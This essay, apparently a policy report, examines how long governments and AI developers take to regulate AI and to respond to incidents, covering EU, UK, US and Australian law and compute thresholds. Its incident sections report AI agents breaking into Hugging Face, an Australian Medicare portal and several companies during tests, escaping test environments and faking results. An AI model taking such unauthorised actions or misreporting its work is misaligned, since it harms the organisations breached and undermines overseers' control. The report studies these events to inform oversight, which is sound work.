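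The length of the delay also depends on the start date. EU governments had a draft article on general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Measured from that draft, the decision delay was about 30 months, the longest part of the total. But the public had not yet seen a reason to hurry, and the draft would have required little.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office used the new powers within weeks, making its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU could have saved a full year by starting enforcement when the duties began, more than twice the time it could have saved by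 skipping every legal check after the December 2023 agreement.

### Deadlines that move

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems show that the wait before a law applies can grow after lawmakers have set it. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They leave the technical detail to standards, and European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering them. In November 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed postponing the rules as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

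The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. They delayed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The EU took eight months to adopt the amendments, compared with 37 for the Act.

International standards have been slow as well. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, reports a complaint by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. He said that an international standard for managing AI risks had taken four to five years to develop, which was far too long. This was a remark at a meeting, not an official timeline. But the standards bodies ISO and IEC published their first AI risk management standard in 2023, so on his figures they began it in about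 2018 or 2019, before GPT-3 existed. A standard for how a company organises its risk management can still be useful after that long, because it hardly depends on the model, but a standard test for a dangerous ability would probably be out of date.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, postponed its start date once, and replaced it two years after passage, before it had ever taken effect. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement had removed many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The long implementation period that lets companies prepare for a law also gives its opponents time to undo it.

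Implementation continues after a law takes effect. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still discussing the choices California had to make in carrying it out.

### Governments that have not decided

Britain has no frontier AI law and has not published a bill for one. In 2023 the Conservative government left AI to existing regulators, and in July 2024 the new Labour government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Mondaq reported that ministers had not published a consultation by mid-September 2026. Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its development.

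At the end of November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for urgent international agreement on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The government wants that agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for an agreement may produce better rules, since a national law can't stop a foreign developer from training a model, but it also makes how long Britain takes to decide depend on other governments.

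In the meantime, the AI Security Institute tests models only if their developers agree. Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, the first time a developer had withheld a major model. The government may get some powers sooner. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

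In the United States, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, about three months after Trahan read Anthropic's warning. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding certain new duties for AI developers. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

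The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority, and think the states may move faster than Congress. In 2025, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills their legislators had introduced.

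### The MIT study of federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 664 days for the time from proposal to enactment. The study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner organisations, covers 684 federal documents about AI, both proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026.

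Hung and colleagues measured how many documents mentioned each of 24 risks and 14 economic sectors, and how often those documents described actual safeguards. They used an AI model to classify the documents, after comparing it with human reviewers on only six. They then compared the results with a survey in which 272 experts had rated each sector's vulnerability. The study was not designed to measure speed.

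According to the paper's discussion section, several laws took over a year to enact. For example, one section of a law on flood forecasting, which names AI as a possible research topic for a fellowship programme, took 664 days. A law on AI training for government buyers took 445 days, and a section of a law against human trafficking took 435.

These three examples don't show the average delay, because Hung and colleagues chose them to illustrate long ones. Calculating an average would require the dates of every enacted law in the collection, and it would still exclude bills that never passed. The examples are also poor evidence about urgent AI legislation. Members of Congress introduced all three bills in 2021 and passed them in 2022, so none was a response to ChatGPT, and there was little reason to rush a fellowship programme.

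How long a law took also depends on when the count begins. The Take It Down Act took 335 days from its first introduction, but only 123 from its reintroduction in the next Congress. Hung and colleagues compare their examples with the fewer than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the time between releases is a poor measure of progress.

For each of the 24 risks in the study, at most half of the documents that mentioned it described safeguards in detail. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the risks, yet only 20% of the documents on fraud and scams mentioned finance. Nine of the 684 documents mentioned risks from many AI agents interacting, and one did so in detail. Six months after the study's cut-off, hundreds of OpenAI's agents together attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

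### How a rule ages

A law can become outdated after it takes effect if it defines what it covers by a technical property that stops being a good measure of danger. The clearest example is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The California and New York laws set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

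The threshold was a reasonable choice, because developers can estimate the number before training begins and more compute used to mean a more capable model. A common approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the EU's line.

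The threshold doesn't count inference-time scaling, which uses extra compute to let the same model work longer on each answer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> for this model. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, and one that follows a million tokens of reasoning takes about a thousand times as many. A billion answers with that much reasoning would use about 22 times the compute of the training run.

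Lawmakers have closed part of this gap. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason at length. The state doesn't count the reasoning itself.

More efficient training also makes the threshold less effective. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years, and the American laws would then not cover it. Reuel and Undheim add that developers may split one model into several, each just below the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer unusual, because cheaper chips let more developers cross it.

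A wrong threshold does less harm if it is easy to correct. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, although Reuel and Undheim write that the Act has no provision for updating it. The Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. In California, a state agency must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

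Rules that name a harmful result go out of date more slowly than rules that rely on a technical measure. The Take It Down Act applies to an intimate image of a real person whichever program made it, so better image generators don't make it outdated. But lawmakers can't easily describe the results of dangers nobody has seen yet, and a rough measure such as compute may be the best available until there are reliable tests.

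Fixed time periods in legislation can also prove too long when AI is changing quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" about a federal proposal to block state rules for that long.

### Whether the law lags at all

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has argued since the 2000s that most new technology needs no new law, because general rules on contracts, injuries and crimes already apply to it. She therefore considers it inaccurate to describe law as racing to catch up with technology. "Recurring Dilemmas" (2007) distinguishes four legal problems that new technology can create: a new activity may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, an existing rule may cover too much or too little, or an existing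 rule may have lost its purpose.

Problems in AI law take very different amounts of time to fix. Publishing a model's weights is a new activity that may need its own rule, which a parliament would have to pass. The compute threshold covers too little, but an agency with the right powers can change it. A rule that lets banks accept a voice as proof of identity has lost its purpose now that software can imitate voices, and the regulator can withdraw it.

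An authority can sometimes clarify an unclear rule within weeks. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in a primary election. A 1991 US law already restricted calls that used an "artificial" voice. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission announced that the restriction covered AI-generated voices, with immediate effect. The response took 18 days, less than a tenth of the shortest total in the table.

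Courts are slower, but they can also act without new statutes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay.

The table above therefore makes legal responses to AI look slower than they are, because it lists only new AI laws. The MIT study has the same bias. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their collection excludes most general laws, and that finance and healthcare are already heavily regulated. Bennett Moses is right that counting AI statutes is a poor way to find out whether AI is governed.

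Her argument doesn't show that existing law is sufficient, and she doesn't claim that it is. A lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt, and needs a victim who can prove the cause and a defendant who can pay. The threat of a lawsuit can make companies careful in advance, but less so when victims can't tell which model a criminal used. A developer that might cause damage far beyond its assets also has too little to lose from liability.

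### What the law reaches

Existing law handles AI harms best when there is an identifiable victim and a company within the court's reach. Examples are fraud by known offenders, faulty products, discrimination in hiring and misuse of personal data. In the voice-imitation example, the regulator needed no AI law because it already had authority over the banks, and it was slow for other reasons.

The frontier laws target rarer and larger dangers. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* puts California's threshold for a catastrophic risk at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Thefts of €100 million using an imitated voice would fall far below that threshold. The heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

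These laws mostly require developers to describe and report what they do. The California, New York and Illinois laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI. Illinois also requires independent audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. Publication may get information to state officials sooner, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a dangerous release. The penalties are modest. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion risks at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York, compared with up to $600 million in the EU.

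AI laws only partly cover models that developers are still testing. Some legal experts argue that the EU Act applies only to models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act applies to an escape only after it has happened. New York will require large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of their internal use of models every three months, which is about as long as the time horizon takes to double.

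British law offers even less here. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wanted safeguards to apply while developers are building a system, and found too few for models whose release nobody can reverse. Every country has too few safeguards for a model once its weights are public.

Gradual harms are the hardest for these laws to address. If AI slowly lowers wages in an occupation, no single company has broken a rule and no worker can show which model caused the loss. Only 36 of the 684 federal documents mentioned inequality or worse jobs as a risk of AI, and seven of those described safeguards in detail.

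## How quickly the AI incidents of 2026 were found and answered

It is easier to establish when a break-in happened than when an AI law became necessary. Between April and September 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed computers or online services without permission during training or testing, which none of the developers had intended. The companies, their victims and the Australian government have since released enough dates to work out many of the delays in discovering and responding to these incidents.

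| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When it became public | First known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | 19 July: OpenAI stops the tests |
| OpenAI's agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 14 September: the agency is working on repairs |
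| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Late July | – | 30 July | By 31 August: Anthropic pauses some tests and training |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Late July | – | 18 September | Before 18 September: the testing firm fixes its set-up |
| OpenAI's agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | – | By 25 September | By 25 September: OpenAI pauses work on its best models |

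The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and a dash marks a missing date.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. Agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to do better on the test. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement and announced the break-in on 16 July, when it still didn't know who was responsible.

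OpenAI didn't know at first that its models were involved either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

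OpenAI's longest delay was in learning that its agents were probably responsible, which took nine days from the first break-in. It took five more days to stop the research model completely. Staff reacted quickly to the alert, but the attack had ended six days earlier, so they could only prevent another one.

If the count starts with OpenAI's earlier warnings, the decision delay becomes the longest. On 27 June an alert led staff to find agents in the same kind of test behaving unexpectedly inside the company's network. The responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents had taken control of an internal system, staff opened a security incident, took the system offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI had an alert 14 days before the attack, and took 22 days from that alert to stop the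 tests and keep them stopped.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another, so the response was slow partly because information moved slowly inside the company. It also accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts were false alarms, so the advice of 27 June is hard to judge. But a false alarm would have meant little more than a paused test. OpenAI is now writing severity levels that determine in advance which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a run.

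### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the portal, which is run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

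| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |
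| OpenAI answers questions in parliament | 6 October | 109 |
| The government accepts a review's 18 recommendations | 10 November | 144 |

The Australian prime minister's office heard about the breach after 92 days. For the first 54, OpenAI had apparently not noticed it. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but didn't tell Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office through the Australian government, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day.

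OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. The company had other ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, if the news aggregator HeadTopics is right in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

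A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. To avoid the first 54 days of delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search old records, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

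The known damage was small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The 29 days of silence mattered more because a criminal could have used the same flaw until Services Australia repaired the portal, and only OpenAI knew to warn the agency.

### One testing firm, several developers

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran the tests in which Gemini broke into three companies in May. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) links the same problem to breaches by models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and reports that Irregular notified all the developers in late July. Each developer decided for itself when to publish.

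Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed its own case in August. Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, seven to nine weeks after Irregular's notice and after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

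Google believed it didn't need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's Claude, which did not stop when it realised that it was accessing real companies. Google may therefore have had less to report. It also told the authorities and the three companies, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, and this does more to limit harm than a public statement. But a public statement lets other developers check their own tests for the same fault, and no rule required anyone outside Google to review its decision.

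In both cases the longest delay came before the developer knew about the breaches. If "late July" means 20 July or after, Anthropic's earliest breaches went undetected for 11 to 17 weeks and Google's for 7 to 13. These delays seem to have ended when an outside firm looked into its own tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, shortly after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns.

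### The companies' pauses

Companies responded mainly by pausing their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for two weeks in August the company stopped training its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

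On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted a chatbot outside the company, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If that incident prompted the pause, OpenAI took at most five days to decide on it. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, which would make the delay weeks or months.

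Three days later Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC, notes that the postponement came only a few days after Australia disclosed the Medicare breach.

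These pauses were the fastest substantial responses to the incidents, because a company can stop its own computers without a vote or a consultation. They were also short. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting its August hold, and a later version, Astra 6.2, was out by late November, about two months after OpenAI shelved 6.1. The company may have fixed the faults in that time, but outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI decided when to start each pause and when it had done enough to end it. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

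| Incident | From the event until the developer knew | From then until the public knew | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day for OpenAI's role | Information, or decision if counted from the June alert |
| Medicare | 54 days | 43 days | Information |
| Anthropic | 11–17 weeks for the earliest breaches | At most 10 days | Information |
| Gemini | 7–13 weeks | 7–9 weeks | Information |
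| OpenAI, 20 September | At most 5 days | At most 5 days | Unclear |

### What governments did

Governments took longer, and most of what they produced was not binding. Times in the table are measured from 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack.

| Date | Step | Days after 21 July | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | European Commission sends its first formal information requests under the AI Act | 34 | Companies can be fined for not answering |
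| 5–11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | 46–52 | None on AI safety by itself |
| 25 September | US announces a channel with China for AI incidents | 66 | None |
| 29 September | Donald Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord | 70 | None |
| 30 September | Official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI developers | 71 | An investigation, with no order yet |

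The Commission's requests for information are the clearest binding step. They came 22 days after it gained its enforcement powers. This fits the pattern from earlier crises, in which authorities acted sooner when they already had the power they needed. If the Hugging Face attack had happened a year earlier, the Commission would have had nothing to enforce. A request for information doesn't stop a model, though, and the Commission needs a further decision to order restrictions.

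*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), by Axios, reports that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but they had begun drafting it in April. Treating everything that happened after July as a response to the attack would wrongly include both.

Under the White House accord, the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. The accord took ten weeks, much less time than any American law on AI has taken, partly because the companies were willing to accept an agreement without penalties. An auditor with real access could still shorten the delay in learning about the next incident. The channel with China might do the same for incidents across borders,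 if each government is willing to admit to the other that one of its companies has lost control of an agent. The two sides agreed to hold their next exchange by November, but neither committed to reporting anything.

Australia's promises went furthest. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said AI companies would have to follow mandatory safeguards and report security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A new regulator would test models independently and impose penalties. The review he was accepting is more cautious. It recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not publish the findings behind the review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations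 on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date.

The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so a binding law will come at least 16 weeks after OpenAI's email and probably much later. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to oppose the reporting rule. Both told parliament they would welcome one and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

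It is also unclear how much of this Australia did because of the breach. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) describes plans for AI safeguards that ministers published on 21 July, seven weeks before they could have known about the breach. Before the breach became known, Parliament had also set up the committee that questioned Kwon, and Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists security as one of many subjects the committee was to cover. The breach probably led to the reporting rule and a proposed offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, and made the rest more urgent.

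### How reliable the dates are

Most of the dates come from the companies whose speed they measure. OpenAI did let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But their investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, so it leaves out OpenAI's response, from the alert on 19 July to the shutdown on 25 July. OpenAI set this limit, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

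Some of the details also changed as the companies learned more. A week after Hugging Face's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face later corrected the attack's length, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In August, Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dated OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on a conference talk. OpenAI's later report puts it a day later. A difference of one day hardly matters for the Medicare case, where emails provide an independent record from 10 September onwards. However, the split between 54 and 29 days depends on OpenAI's own records. If its staff had found the breach before 12 August, the company kept quiet for longer than 29 days.

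The five cases are also a small share of the known incidents. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to have access to the models and their training data.

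The incidents that reached the news may not be typical. Newspapers have little reason to report on an agent that a monitor stops within a minute, so the table may make developers look slower than they usually are. It may also make them look faster, because it leaves out breaches that nobody has found yet, and those have the longest delays. OpenAI is searching its records back to November 2025, using about 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If a breach from that month came to light in December 2026, it would have gone undetected for about 13 months, far longer than any in the table. Other developers may have similar breaches in their records that they have not searched for.

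## Attempts to shorten the delays or slow the technology

In most of the 2026 incidents, the longest delay came before the developer knew what its agents had done. Governments and companies have tried to find out, decide and act sooner. In autumn 2026, the head of one leading AI company said the technology itself also has to slow down.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release can end the information delay while only the developer has the model. In the voice-imitation example, testing in the first four weeks would have revealed the ability at least 12 weeks before the bank's report. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models this way. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

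Testers can also fall behind AI capabilities. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no planted weakness, and told AI agents to take control of its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the test and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows 2.4 times during five months of preparation.

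AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The result doesn't show that AI can break into any well-defended company, but it was a warning to defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they can't patch them. The centre's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Many organisations had not followed it before, so the implementation delay may now matter more than the information delay.

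AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it lost access twice in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, although it had let similar American organisations test it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to do this, but nobody had confirmed it and the company declined to comment, according to the Financial Times' account, relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

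Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It restored access after 17 days, following lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Seventeen days is far less time than it takes to pass a law, but a delay that long can use up most of the time available for testing a model before release, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

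### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. They can watch training and internal use, which a test of the finished model misses. Anthropic committed itself to this arrangement in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares the evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

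OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

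This work has only just begun. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic produced detailed evidence about AI-assisted research, but Anthropic redacted much of it. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Evaluators working under these terms may quickly tell a company about a problem that governments and the public learn of much later.

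Amodei's comparison with banking also shows the limits of access, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had both access and legal power and still acted too late. Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a training run. Whether they shorten the response time will depend on who receives their warnings and what that person must do in response.

### Reporting deadlines

Reporting deadlines limit how long a developer can know about an incident before it tells an authority.

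| Rule | Deadline after the developer knows |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

All of these are shorter than the 29 days that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach without telling Australia. But California's law, SB 53, would probably not have covered the breach. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Reports under SB 53 go to California's emergency services office, so a report alone would not have helped an Australian agency with a flaw in its portal. A duty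 to warn the victim would have been more useful.

Nobody outside government can yet tell how well the California deadline works, because the office's first public summary of reports is not due until 2027. Such deadlines also don't help while the developer is unaware of an incident. Victims sometimes know first, as Hugging Face did in July. Butcher reports that Britain plans to tighten the rules for how critical infrastructure operators report AI-related breaches, which could reveal such cases sooner.

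### Company triggers and the dropped pledge

AI companies' safety frameworks are meant to shorten the decision delay by having companies decide in advance which safeguards they will add when a model reaches a given capability. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with little training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy prescribed for that danger. The trigger seems to have worked as intended, because Anthropic acted without waiting for proof of the danger.

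The policy also contained a much more demanding promise to pause training if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise after less than two and a half years, when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

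A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the new condition removes the promise in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Though only one case, the episode is good evidence that a company can follow its own trigger when it requires extra safeguards and abandon it when it threatens the company's position.

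Anthropic has since slowed down without the pledge. It postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Yet *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is too early to know whether any rival will copy the delay.

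Another weakness is that each company judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and Cotra of METR, for example, reached different conclusions about whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to require extra precautions. An outside evaluator could settle such disputes faster, but only if the company has agreed beforehand to accept its decision.

### Delegated powers and soft law

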